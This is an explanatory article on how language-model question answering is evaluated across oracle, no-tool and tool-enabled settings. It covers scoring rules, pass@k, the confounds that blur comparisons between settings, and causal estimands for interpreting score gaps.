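# Oracle, no-tool and tool-enabled settings in language-model question answering: what each comparison can and cannot isolate

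## Where a language model's answers come from and how question answering is scored

Question answering is a standard test of a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An evaluator gives the model a question with a known answer and checks the reply. Three settings are common. In the oracle setting, the prompt contains the question and the gold evidence, meaning the facts, passages or documents that annotators marked as supporting the correct answer. In the no-tool setting, which many papers call closed-book, the prompt contains only the question. In the tool-enabled setting, the prompt also contains only the question, but the model may call tools such as web search.

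Evaluators often run the same questions in two of these settings and subtract one score from the other. Whether a large gap between oracle and tool-enabled scores shows that the system searches badly, for example, depends on where correct answers can come from and how graders judge correctness.

### Sources of a correct answer

A language model can state many facts without consulting documents at test time, because training stores information from the training text in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) compared a model that relies on it to a student taking a closed-book exam, and a system with access to documents to a student taking an open-book exam.

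The answer can also come from text in the prompt. *NanoKnow* (2026) compared this source with what models learn in training, using nanochat, a family of small models with public training data. Larger models answered more questions without added text, but every model improved sharply when the prompt included a passage from its training data that contained the answer. Supplying text that a model has already trained on can therefore still help. The relative gain was smaller for larger models.

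Tools also add text to the model's context. A search result is included like any other passage, but the model must generate a query to get it, and nobody has checked that it is relevant.

A model can also answer correctly by luck. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) sampled 100 answers from its 113,000 questions about Wikipedia articles and found that 6% were a plain yes or no, which a random guess has a 50% chance of getting right. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of search agents, told models in its no-tool runs to "make your best educated guess" when uncertain. A model can even reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) examined 50 correct answers from a model that reasoned without tools and found that 14% relied on invented facts or steps, compared with 6% with Wikipedia search.

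### One question in three settings

Most HotpotQA questions need two documents. For example, one question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. The answer is Malfunkshun.

In the oracle setting, the prompt contains that question and two paragraphs. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone says that its frontman, Andrew Wood, died only days before the album's scheduled release. The other paragraph describes *Return to Olympus*, the only album by Malfunkshun, and says that the band's lead singer was Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone. Annotators marked five of the eight sentences as supporting facts. The model has to connect the two mentions of Wood and copy out a name already in the prompt. This is evidence synthesis, which means turning evidence already in the context into a correct answer.

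In the no-tool setting, the prompt holds the question and perhaps some instructions. *LiveBrowseComp* instructs the model to check each clue against its own knowledge, commit to a candidate that fits most of them and put the final answer between tags. To answer properly, the model must recall who died and which band he had sung in before. It could also skip the first step and still give the same graded answer, Malfunkshun, because the two bands often appear together in print.

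In the tool-enabled setting, the prompt contains the question and a description of the tools. Yao and colleagues gave their model three commands. One returned the first five sentences of a named Wikipedia article, one found the next sentence in that article containing a given string, and one submitted the answer. A successful run might begin by requesting the Mother Love Bone article, whose opening sentences name Wood and date his death. Those sentences don't mention Malfunkshun or *Return to Olympus*, so the model has to choose what to request next. It would probably request the article on Wood himself, which is not one of the two gold paragraphs but could answer the question just as well. The run would then end with a right answer and an evidence coverage (the share of the gold evidence that the system retrieved) of one half.

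### The agent loop, the retriever and the harness

The pattern in that run is the agent loop, and Yao and colleagues gave an early statement of it. The model writes a thought and then an action. Software carries out the action and appends the result, called an observation, and the model continues from the lengthened text until it submits an answer. In their notation the context at step $t$ is

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

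where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action. A thought has no effect on the outside world and returns no observation; it only extends the context. But everything the model does later depends on that context, so a misreading at step two is still there at step seven. Seven was their limit on HotpotQA.

Current agents run the same loop for much longer. *LiveBrowseComp* allows 250 steps and 256,000 tokens of context (a token is a word or a piece of one), and provides tools for searching the web, opening a page and running Python code. When the model reaches either limit, the software inserts an instruction to answer from whatever it has gathered.

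A search tool relies on a retriever, the component that ranks documents against a query. BM25, the classic method, scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Embedding retrievers turn the query and each document into lists of numbers and look for documents whose numbers are close to the query's, so they can find documents that share no words with it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *BrowseComp-Plus*, using 830 questions from BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of hard web-search questions, and a fixed library of about 100,000 documents in place of the live web. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with an embedding retriever. The search tool returned five results at a time and showed only the first 512 tokens of each. For 13.5% of the questions, this cutoff removed the answer from every document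 that contained it.

The harness is the software that prompts the model, runs its tool calls, enforces limits and records the answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides it into an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which assigns tasks and grades results. Under this division, a score for "an agent" measures the model and the agent harness together. The evaluation harness also keeps the trajectory, which is the full record of a run's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer.

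### Scoring an answer

Exact match, the older scoring rule, gives one point if the answer and the reference are the same string and none otherwise. Graders first convert both to lower case and remove articles, punctuation and extra spaces. F1 gives partial credit by taking the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If the reference is "Malfunkshun", the answer "the band Malfunkshun" scores zero on exact match. Removing the article leaves two words, one of which matches, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

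Exact match marks many correct answers wrong. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 replies that it had marked wrong and judged only 62% of them to be actually wrong. One reply gave an actress's full name, Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew, where the reference had Kate Mulgrew. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) had Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, answer HotpotQA questions with the context supplied. It scored 7.1% under exact match and 89.0% when a language model judged its answers.

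Roberts and colleagues expected systems that read documents to have fewer correct answers marked wrong for their wording than systems that answer from memory. This makes sense, since a system that reads a passage can copy its wording. Part of an exact-match gap between oracle and no-tool scores may therefore come from differences in phrasing.

Many current evaluations use a model as judge instead. In *LiveBrowseComp*, the judge receives the question, the response and the reference answer. It is instructed to extract the final answer from the response and decide only whether it matches the reference, without trying to solve the problem. Ho and colleagues compared the scoring methods with human verdicts on 1,288 answers. The average correlation was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best of three judge models, though judges had more trouble with some kinds of answer, such as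 job titles. *ListQA* (2026) reports that a judge model and human graders agreed on 92.8% of 3,313 answer elements, and that the judge was slightly stricter. If errors in the remaining 7% or so affect the scores in both settings equally, they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Otherwise, they can hide a difference of two or three points.

Models also vary from one attempt to the next. Pass@1 is the chance of a correct answer on a single attempt, and evaluators often estimate it by averaging over several (avg@4 is the average over four). Pass@4 counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

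$$\text{pass@4} = 1 - (1-p)^4,$$

so a 25% chance becomes 68%, and a coin answering a yes/no question reaches 94%. On a whole test the result depends on how the successes are spread. A model that always solves a quarter of the questions and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of 25% as well.

Subtracting a pass@4 score from an average over attempts misstates the gain from tools. In *LiveBrowseComp*'s runs, the open-weight model MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp without tools and 73.0% with them, both at pass@4, a gain of 28.5 points. Its average over four tool-enabled attempts was 60.4%, and subtracting the no-tool pass@4 score from that average would give a gain of only 15.9 points.

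### From partial inputs to search agents

Evaluators were withholding parts of the input long before language models could search. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested existing systems on reading comprehension, where a system answers from a supplied passage, and randomised either the question or the passage. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a synthetic benchmark, systems with no usable question still scored above 50%. On the verb questions of a test made from children's books, a system with no usable passage beat the full system, 55.7% to 52.5%. On the popular SQuAD benchmark, however, the system needed the passage to score well, and F1 fell from 79.1 to 4.0 without it. Kaushik and Lipton asked that every new dataset come with such baselines.

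HotpotQA appeared the same year in two versions. The distractor version mixed the two gold paragraphs with eight distracting ones. The full-wiki version supplied no paragraphs, so the system had to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The baseline system's exact-match score was 45% on the distractor version and 25% on full-wiki, a drop that Yang and colleagues attributed largely to retrieval. Two years later, Roberts and colleagues removed the documents and called the task "closed-book question answering". They described reading comprehension as the version with the "oracle context".

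The HotpotQA baseline retrieved once per question. Later search agents retrieve repeatedly and can use earlier results to word each new query. GPT-5, for example, made more than 20 searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus.

### Failing to find and failing to use

With so many steps, a wrong answer is harder to explain, because the system may have failed to find the evidence or found it and failed to use it. Xia (2026) argues in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish these failures, because a model can also answer wrongly when given every required passage. One result from Chen and colleagues seems to point strongly to a failure to find the evidence. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 14.6% of their questions when it had to search with BM25 and 93.5% when the prompt contained the supporting documents.

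The evidence from trajectories is more mixed. *CIVI* (2026) traced the errors of ten models on questions about civic information. On average, the model had not searched in 34.5% of the errors, and in another 37.6% it had searched without retrieving the authoritative page. Together these made up 49% of DeepSeek V3.2's errors and 93% of Gemini 3 Flash's, so the answer to the diagnostic question varies widely between models. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that every agent's average share of gold evidence retrieved exceeded its accuracy, by 4.6 to 14.0 points. This suggests that agents sometimes fail to use what they find, but it is not conclusive, because an agent that retrieves four of five necessary documents may still be unable to answer.

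Some failures are hard to classify as either a failure to find evidence or a failure to use it. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) includes a run in which the correct answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid. Three of the four gold pages appeared in the agent's search results, but it opened a page listing the largest mosques instead and answered "Faisal Mosque". In another run, the agent opened a gold page containing the answer, "Red", but replied "white". The second run is clearly a failure to use evidence. The first is a failure to find evidence only if a page has to be opened to count as found. The difference between an oracle score and a tool-enabled score does not distinguish between the two runs.

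## The three settings and the cases that blur them

### Two factors and four cells

The oracle and tool-enabled settings differ both in whether the prompt contains the gold evidence and in whether the model can call tools. Varying these separately gives four combinations, of which evaluators usually run three.

| | Tools off | Tools on |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence in the prompt | No-tool setting | Tool-enabled setting |
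| Gold evidence in the prompt | Oracle setting | Evidence plus tools |

*CORTEX* (2026), a benchmark whose questions each draw on two gold documents, has a closed-book setting, an oracle setting and two search settings, one with a single search and one with repeated searches. Both search settings fall in the tool-enabled cell, and the evidence-plus-tools cell is empty. Other evaluations fill fewer cells. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tested a model with tools and then with the question alone, but had no oracle setting. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had oracle and tool-enabled settings but no no-tool setting. That setting was less necessary because the paper's benchmark, MPW-Bench, asks about invented future events that no model can remember.

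Without a score for the evidence-plus-tools cell, an evaluator can't tell how much of the gap between oracle and tool-enabled scores comes from missing evidence and how much from the tools themselves. Suppose a model scores 90% in the oracle setting and 60% in the tool-enabled setting. If it scores 88% with both evidence and tools, adding tools lowered its score by only 2 points, and the other 28 come from not having the evidence at the start. If it scores 70%, it lost 20 of the 30 points even though it had all the evidence, so a better search engine would not recover them.

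*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes a condition in which an agent receives clean evidence and keeps its tools on. Its accuracy differed by no more than about four points from that of the same agent reading evidence mixed with distracting sentences.

The grid also combines two cases in its tool-enabled cell: evidence that isn't in the prompt may be within reach of the tools or out of reach. *LiveBrowseComp* includes an evidence-blocked setting, in which search works but the index holds no document that supports the correct answer, only irrelevant and misleading ones. Every model tested did worse in this setting than with no tools. On the live web, an evaluator can't be sure that the evidence is still within reach, because pages change and disappear after annotators have read them.

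### How much an oracle gives away

"Oracle" has other meanings in this literature. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses it for the reference that an evaluation scores answers against. Even when it means help given to the model, the amount of help varies widely.

| The model receives | It no longer has to | It still has to |
|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | Search | Locate the relevant passages, work out the steps and combine the facts |
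| Marked passages | Search or sift through long documents | Work out the steps and combine the facts |
| Atomic facts | Search, read closely or break the question into parts | Combine the facts |
| A list of relevant files | Work out which sources matter | Open and read them, work out the steps and combine the facts |
| A plan | Work out the steps | Find and read the evidence, then carry out the plan |
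| The answer | Solve the problem | Report the answer |

Supplying whole documents leaves the most reading to the model, and sometimes they don't fit in its context window. In Chen, Ma and colleagues' oracle runs on BrowseComp-Plus, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B scored 83.3%. It failed on 50 of the 830 questions because the documents exceeded its context window. Those failures make up more than a third of its errors, and they don't measure how well it synthesizes evidence.

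Marked passages avoid most of this. *OKBench* (2025) supplies the exact passage that contains the answer. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025), which tests questions about a company's internal records, supplies only the evidence linked to each question when the benchmark was built, about 0.2% of the full data. Models given this evidence still struggled, and the paper attributes this to the evidence not containing the human-designed reasoning steps behind the reference answers.

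Atomic facts contain many of the results that a model would otherwise have to work out from source documents. Chen, Shen and colleagues had a language model break each MPW-Bench question into facts too small to divide further, and their oracle prompt lists them all. One question asks whether Manchester United or Borussia Dortmund will get more playing time from players under 21 who move directly between the two clubs over two future seasons. Given news reports and squad lists, a model would have to find every transfer in both directions, work out each player's age on the day of the transfer, drop those who were too old, and add up the remaining players' minutes, excluding friendlies.

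The list of seven facts already contains the results of this work. It gives the names of two players, their age on the transfer date (19 for both), and their minutes excluding friendlies, which were 1,830 for Dortmund and 540 for United. The last fact is that no other transfers qualify, which few real documents would state. The only remaining steps are to identify which player joined which club and to see that 1,830 is more than 540.

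The list also shows the model what to search for, because each fact pairs a description of the information needed with its value. In the tool-enabled runs, a simulated search engine returns a value only when the model searches for a single fact. The difference between oracle and tool-enabled scores on MPW-Bench therefore includes points lost in breaking the question into parts as well as in finding each part. When the oracle consists of documents instead, the model has to break up the question in both settings.

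Some oracles supply directions instead of evidence. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on natural disasters, with a package of files for each event. A package typically holds 34 files, and a task needs about seven sources on average. The relevant-file oracle names the files that the reference analysis used. The evidence-map oracle adds the role of each source and the intermediate quantities, and the planning oracle gives only a short plan. The tools stay on in all three conditions because the agent still has to open the files, so these conditions belong in the grid as tool-enabled runs with a hint.

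*ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark for academic research agents, also gives the model a reference plan and leaves the retrieval and reasoning to it. The plan raised one system's accuracy by 12 points, while the plans in EarthVerse had no clear effect.

At the extreme, an oracle can supply the answer itself. In one of Zhang and colleagues' conditions, every tool call returns the correct final answer, which the model only has to recognise and report. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives agents a tool that scores their current submission against the reference solution on demand. The tool supplies no evidence, but on a yes/no question a single call would reveal the answer.

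Oracle scores are hard to compare without knowing what each prompt contained. Qwen3-32B scored 83.3% with documents on BrowseComp-Plus and 91.0% with atomic facts on MPW-Bench. The questions also differ, so we can't tell how much of the 7.7-point difference comes from the extra help that atomic facts provide over documents.

### Runs that don't match their labels

Zhang and colleagues call one of their conditions NoTool-CoT (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out step by step). The prompt contains numbered pieces of information, some of them noise, and the model has to pick out the relevant ones. On HotpotQA questions, the pieces include the supporting sentences, so the run belongs in the oracle cell, with distractors added. GPT-4.1-mini's score of 87.1% therefore doesn't measure what the model remembers. The tool-using agent gets the same pieces in its prompt,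 so it belongs in the evidence-plus-tools cell even though its tools include a sentence search.

The label affects how readers interpret the results. Zhang and colleagues looked at HotpotQA questions that Qwen3-4B answered correctly with working tools but not with dummy tools. The model also answered 88% of these questions correctly in the NoTool-CoT run. They take this to indicate that retrieval often returns information the model could have recovered from its parametric knowledge, but the model could instead have read that information in the prompt.

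An evaluator can't detect this kind of mislabelling from tool logs alone because, as Flynt points out, evidence that a harness places in the prompt beforehand never appears in the trace of tool calls. The evaluator has to save the full prompt as well.

A prompt can also contain the gold evidence mixed in with all the other available material. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* has a long-context setting that includes all the data on a product, and Cui and colleagues have one that includes every readable file in a package. The model has no tools and doesn't need any to reach the evidence, but it isn't told which lines matter. This is best treated as a separate setting, because in an oracle prompt someone who knows which evidence supports the answer has chosen the text. HotpotQA's distractor version, with two gold paragraphs among ten, lies between this setting and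 the oracle one. Very long prompts also cause errors, so a low score with everything included does not prove that a model is bad at selecting evidence.

No-tool and oracle runs are also less clear-cut when the model has been trained to use tools. An evaluator can disable the tools in the harness, or leave them on and tell the model not to use them. If the tools stay on, the model may still search, so the evaluator has to check the trajectories for calls. Disabling the tools prevents searches, but a model trained to search may try to call a tool that isn't there and never reach an answer.

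This may have happened in MPW-Bench's oracle runs, where tools were off. MiniMax-m2 beat Qwen3-32B when both had to search, but in the oracle runs it scored about 67% on easy, medium and hard questions alike. Qwen3-32B fell from 95% on easy questions to 86% on hard ones. Harder questions require combining more facts, so a model that struggled with this should do worse on them. MiniMax-m2's flat score suggests some other problem, perhaps attempted tool calls or badly formatted answers, but Chen, Shen and colleagues don't identify one.

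Other models have tools but rarely call them. In MPW-Bench's guided search runs, where the prompt explains how to write good queries, Youtu Agent 7B made two or three searches per hundred questions. It scored 4% to 5%, compared with 68% when it was given the facts. Although these runs belong to the tool-enabled setting, the model behaved like a no-tool model on nearly every question.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that, for this reason, recording only whether tools were enabled is inadequate. It recommends recording how often the model called a tool, with what arguments, how much text the tool returned and when that text entered the context. It also describes removing a task from a comparison because the agent had finished it without using the tool.

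Removing tasks where the model didn't use the tool makes the comparison measure the effect of using the tool rather than of offering it. It can also bias the result. If a model skips the tool mainly on questions it finds easy, the remaining questions are harder than the original set. An unused tool's description is still in the prompt and may affect the answer, so having an unused tool isn't quite the same as having no tool.

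In one study, Cui and colleagues gave agents specialist weather tools that the agents could ignore. In the other, each run had to include at least two successful calls to a particular scientific library or programming environment, and agents sometimes forced unsuitable data into the required method.

A calculator doesn't fit the three settings well, because it supplies computation and no evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave agents only a calculator for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Each problem states all the facts needed to solve it, so the no-tool and oracle settings are the same. We can't learn anything about search from a gap between scores with and without the calculator. The condition in which the tool returns the correct answer doesn't test a perfect calculator either, because a perfect calculator would return the right result for whatever sum the model typed, even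 if it was the wrong sum.

Many tool-enabled runs combine search with computation. Cui and colleagues, for example, gave their agents Python alongside tools for finding and searching files. If the oracle run has no Python, a question that needs a long calculation could be harder there than in the tool-enabled run, even with the evidence supplied. Evaluators can avoid this by offering the same calculator or code tool in every setting, so that only access to search changes. They should then state that the oracle run includes a tool.

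### What has to stay the same

Chen, Shen and colleagues say their settings share one infrastructure and differ only in input constraints and tool availability. For a claim like this to be true, an evaluator has to hold at least the following constant.

| Element | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and the reasoning effort, with runs close together in time if the provider may update the model |
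| Questions | The same list in every setting, including questions that crashed in one of them |
| Decoding | Temperature and other sampling settings, and the number of attempts |
| Answer format | The same tags or fields, and the same rule on guessing or declining to answer |
| Judge | The same model version, instructions and reference answers |
| Limits | The same maximum number of tokens and turns, and the same time limit |
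| Retries | Which failures allow another attempt, how many attempts, and whether the harness repairs malformed answers |

Cui and colleagues report most of these. They set a common limit of 48 turns and 1,800 seconds, use one fixed model to judge the answers, and allow up to two repairs of a badly formatted answer. They don't impose one temperature across providers, but this matters less for comparing settings than for comparing models, as long as each model keeps the same temperature in every setting.

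The value at which an evaluator fixes an element can change the result of a comparison. Cui and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at several levels of reasoning effort, either with tools or with a summary of the evidence in its prompt. With no extra reasoning, the model's answer score was 8 points higher with tools than with the summary. At high effort the gap was 48 points, because more reasoning helped the model with tools and hurt it with the summary. Reporting only one of these levels would have been misleading, even with effort held constant.

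Identical rules can also affect only one setting. Chen, Shen and colleagues stop every run after 32 turns and drop the earliest turns when the context grows too long. An oracle run normally needs one turn, so these rules rarely affect it, but a long search can lose evidence it has already found. Search results are difficult to equalise even between two tool-enabled runs. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) changed only the search provider and asked Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl for up to ten results each, but the amount of text they returned still differed.

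Changing the setting necessarily changes the tool descriptions, the instructions and the length of the context. A model can't use a search tool without a description of it, a prompt with evidence needs different instructions from one without, and both evidence and search results make the context longer.

However, prompts often differ between settings more than they need to. MPW-Bench's oracle prompt calls the model a question-answering agent, while its search prompts call it a "ReAct-paradigm agent" and tell it never to refuse a question. A rule against refusing can raise a score by encouraging guesses, so it should appear in every setting or in none. The guided search prompts also state that each search returns five results, while the unguided prompt states four, which is the number the search engine always returns.

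Evaluators can't hold everything else fixed when they enable tools, but they can measure the effect of some changes, such as the prompt format. Zhang and colleagues added a condition that uses the tool-calling prompt format but provides no tools. Comparing it with the ordinary no-tool prompt isolates the effect of the format.

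## What a difference between two settings measures

### The total effect

Statisticians describe comparisons of this kind with potential outcomes, the results that one unit would have under each treatment. Here the unit is a question and the treatments are the settings. Let $Y_a(x)$ be the score of one run on question $x$ under setting $a$, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since scores vary between attempts, the useful quantity is the expected score over runs, $\mu_a(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y_a(x)]$. The total effect of using setting $a$ in place of setting $a'$ is the average difference over questions:

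$$\tau_{a,a'} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mu_a(x) - \mu_{a'}(x)\right].$$

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 90% of no-tool runs and 70% of tool-enabled runs, and another in 10% and 80%. Tools lower its accuracy by 20 points on the first question and raise it by 70 on the second. Averaged over the two questions, the total effect is a gain of 25 points, which hides the loss on the first.

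An evaluator can run every question in both settings. The difference between the two average scores then estimates the total effect of switching settings, without requiring a theory of how either one works. Medical trials instead assign treatments at random and compare groups, because a patient who takes a drug can't also go without it.

Interpreting a difference between two settings as a causal effect requires two conditions, which *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) states for experiments on conversations with AI systems. Each treatment must be a well-defined intervention, and the outcome for one unit must not depend on the treatment of another. Agents that carry lessons from one task to the next violate the second condition. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) studies web agents of this kind, whose performance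 depends on task order. For ordinary question answering, an evaluator can meet the second condition by clearing the agent's memory after every question.

### Stating the estimand

An estimand is a precise description of the effect that a study sets out to estimate. The idea comes from clinical trials. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) describes the purpose of estimands as giving the people involved a common language. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, sets out five attributes that an estimand must specify. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate tools and reusable procedures in agents, applies the same five attributes to agents.

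The table fills them in for one comparison by Chen, Shen and colleagues, who tested the search agent MindWatcher 32B on MPW-Bench, their set of questions about invented future events.

| Attribute | Oracle against search on MPW-Bench |
|---|---|
| Population | The benchmark's 1,608 questions, from 19 domains such as footballers and camera brands |
| Treatment | The question with all its atomic facts and no tools, against the question with a simulated search engine and no advice on writing queries |
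| Outcome | Whether the answer from one attempt is right, according to a judge model |
| Intercurrent events | The agent's score counts even if it searches little or stops early; the harness ends every run at 32 turns |
| Summary | The difference in mean accuracy: 85.0% minus 38.6%, or about 46 points |

The questions tested are a narrower set than hard search questions in general. Chen, Shen and colleagues began with 2,000 questions and gave Gemini 3 Pro each one three times, along with its facts, to see whether it reached the reference answer. This check and another for contradictions and implausible facts removed 392 questions. A strong model can answer the remaining questions from the facts, which probably raises the oracle scores.

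In a clinical trial, intercurrent events are events after treatment begins that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists, such as a patient stopping the drug. Zhang's examples for agents include never triggering retrieval, ignoring what it returns, infrastructure failures, and running out of steps or tokens.

The FDA's guidance describes five ways to handle such events, and each has a counterpart in question answering. A treatment-policy estimand uses the score whether or not the event occurred, so an agent that never searched still counts. A composite estimand makes the event part of the outcome, for example by scoring a run without an answer as wrong. A hypothetical estimand is based on the score the agent would have received without the event, such as a server crash. A while-on-treatment estimand uses only what came before the event, such as the agent's best answer just before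 it hit the limit. A principal-stratum estimand covers only the questions on which the event would occur, or only those on which it would not.

Whether accuracy is computed over all questions or only the answered ones can change a score greatly. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, 38.0% of Tongyi DeepResearch's runs on BrowseComp-Plus ended without an answer, mostly because the context overflowed. Its accuracy was 52.2% over all questions and 84.1% over those it answered. The questions that caused overflows were harder, and the study's other five agents scored between 10.5% and 59.0% on them, well below their usual scores. The 84.1% figure therefore doesn't estimate how well Tongyi DeepResearch would do without overflows.

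Huang (2026) similarly argues in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* that a leaderboard score summarises one evaluation, and that claiming one system is better than another also requires an estimand and a decision rule. By this standard, many close ranks on public leaderboards don't establish which system is better.

### The effect of a bundle and the credit for its parts

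MindWatcher's 46-point difference is the effect of replacing one set of conditions with another. The oracle prompt supplies the evidence and breaks the question into parts, while the search setting brings a tool description, repeated turns, irrelevant results and a longer context. Measuring all of this together is legitimate, and the FDA's guidance allows a treatment to be a combination or a whole regimen. The evaluator ran both settings on the same questions, so the data identify the combined effect of the change, but not how much any one condition contributes, because no run changed that condition alone.

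Filling all four cells of the grid helps but still doesn't give a single answer. Take a model that scores 40 with no tools, 65 with tools, 90 with gold evidence and 88 with both. The 25-point gap between oracle and tool-enabled scores splits in two ways:

$$90 - 65 = (90 - 88) + (88 - 65) = 2 + 23,$$

$$90 - 65 = (90 - 40) - (65 - 40) = 50 - 25.$$

Supplying the evidence raises the score by 50 points when the model has no tools, but by only 23 when it has them, because search already finds some of the evidence. Tools lower the score by 2 points when the evidence is supplied and raise it by 25 when it isn't. Because the contribution of evidence depends on the tool setting, a report has to state whether the tools were on.

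*Skill-as-Pseudocode* (2026) rewrites an agent's prose instructions as pseudocode, which adds formal descriptions of inputs and outputs, puts action templates first and shortens the text. The agent succeeded on 30 of 134 tasks with the new instructions and 16 with the old ones. Cutting the old prose to the new length gave 18 successes, so brevity explains little of the gain. The templates' share of the gain is harder to determine, because removing them from the new instructions led to 17 fewer successes, more than the whole gain of 14, while supplying them alone gave 9 more than the old prose. Each version ran only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

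*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested every combination of five agent components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection), which took $2^5 = 32$ configurations. A sixth component would double that. In EarthVerse, Cui and colleagues used a method that needs fewer configurations. Each oracle removes one information bottleneck and leaves the model, budget, tools and scoring unchanged. One oracle, for example, gives the model only the names of the useful classes of tool.

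"Tool-enabled" also covers many different treatments. Chen, Ma and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's tool-enabled score on BrowseComp-Plus was 79 points below its oracle score when it searched with BM25, 58 points below with an embedding retriever, and 50 points below when it could also open whole documents. Each gap is a correct total effect for the same model and questions. Live search mixes many versions of the treatment within a single experiment, since rankings and pages change between runs. *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2026) discusses such compound treatments, whose average effect over the versions is still meaningful. That average applies to the mix of versions in the experiment, which may not be the mix that users get.

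Replacing the on/off comparison with a count of tool calls creates another problem. Caetano, Caetano and colleagues (2025) showed in *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* that when a treatment is the sum of several sub-treatments, the effect of the total is a weighted average of their separate effects, and some weights can be negative even with random assignment. For example, a run that opens three pages has one more call than a run that makes two searches, but two fewer searches, so any benefit from searching lowers the estimated effect of the extra call.

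The total effect of having search throughout a run is also different from the effect of any single search. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that proposes to cancel an order and a reviewer who may check the proposal first. The value of this check depends on how the reviewer handles later proposals. The paper therefore defines separate effects for a check with no later checks, a check when later checks are made at random, and a checking policy followed from start to finish. Similarly, the value of a search at step three depends on whether the agent can open the result at step four.

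### Tools with their overhead and tools at equal cost

Turning tools on changes both what the model can read and how much computation a run uses. Across the six agents in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, median context length at the end of a run ranged from 52,000 to 86,000 tokens, while the questions are a few sentences long.

A company deciding whether to turn on search in its current form wants to know the total effect, including overhead, and the price. For that decision, the extra computation is part of the treatment and, as Zhang argues, one of the ways tools have their effect, so it isn't a confound (something that changes along with the factor under study and could itself explain the difference).

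A different question is which setting gives the better score for the same spending. To answer it, the evaluator fixes a cap $B$ and compares the expected scores under that cap:

$$\tau^{B}_{a,a'} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mu^{B}_a(x) - \mu^{B}_{a'}(x)\right].$$

Each setting also needs a rule for how the model uses its token allowance. A no-tool model could reason for longer, or answer twenty times and submit its most common answer. A tool-enabled model has to divide its tokens between search results and reasoning.

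The evaluator has to set the resource cap in advance, because the amount a run uses is one of its outcomes. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as those that ended in a right one. Selecting the tool-enabled runs that turned out to be short would therefore favour runs that ended in a right answer.

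Hajimiri and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison can matter, though on website tasks instead of question answering. They tested three methods that let a web agent build up memories, workflows or reusable programs as it works. Because these methods use extra tokens, they were compared with a plain agent that had none of them but could take 15 steps instead of 10. With Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent completed 44.8% of tasks and used about 74,000 tokens per task. The three methods completed between 39.3% and 41.0% and used between 83,000 and 107,000 tokens per task. With GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent again completed the most tasks, although it used more tokens than two of the three methods.

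The match was approximate because the number of steps only roughly controls the number of tokens. The plain agent's web pages also had duplicate text removed, so the experiment compares the methods against longer runs and deduplicated pages combined. It doesn't refute earlier reports that such methods help an agent with a fixed number of steps, because those reports estimated a different effect.

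### From a gap to a bottleneck

Evaluators often infer a cause from the gap between oracle and tool-enabled scores. They argue that if a system does well when it receives the evidence and badly when it has to search, finding evidence must be the bottleneck. Chen, Shen and colleagues make this argument more carefully, writing that when search scores fall far below the oracle score, the dominant bottleneck is "more plausibly" gathering evidence than an inability to reason from it. They also measured how many of the facts each agent found.

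The argument needs several premises, and each confound attacks a particular one.

| Premise | What can make it false |
|---|---|
| Both scores cover the same questions, and the gap is too large to be chance | Question selection; random variation |
| The system uses evidence that it finds as well as evidence that the evaluator supplies | Longer contexts; tool-format cost; an oracle that does part of the work |
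| Without the evidence, the system answers wrongly | Memorised answers; lucky guesses |
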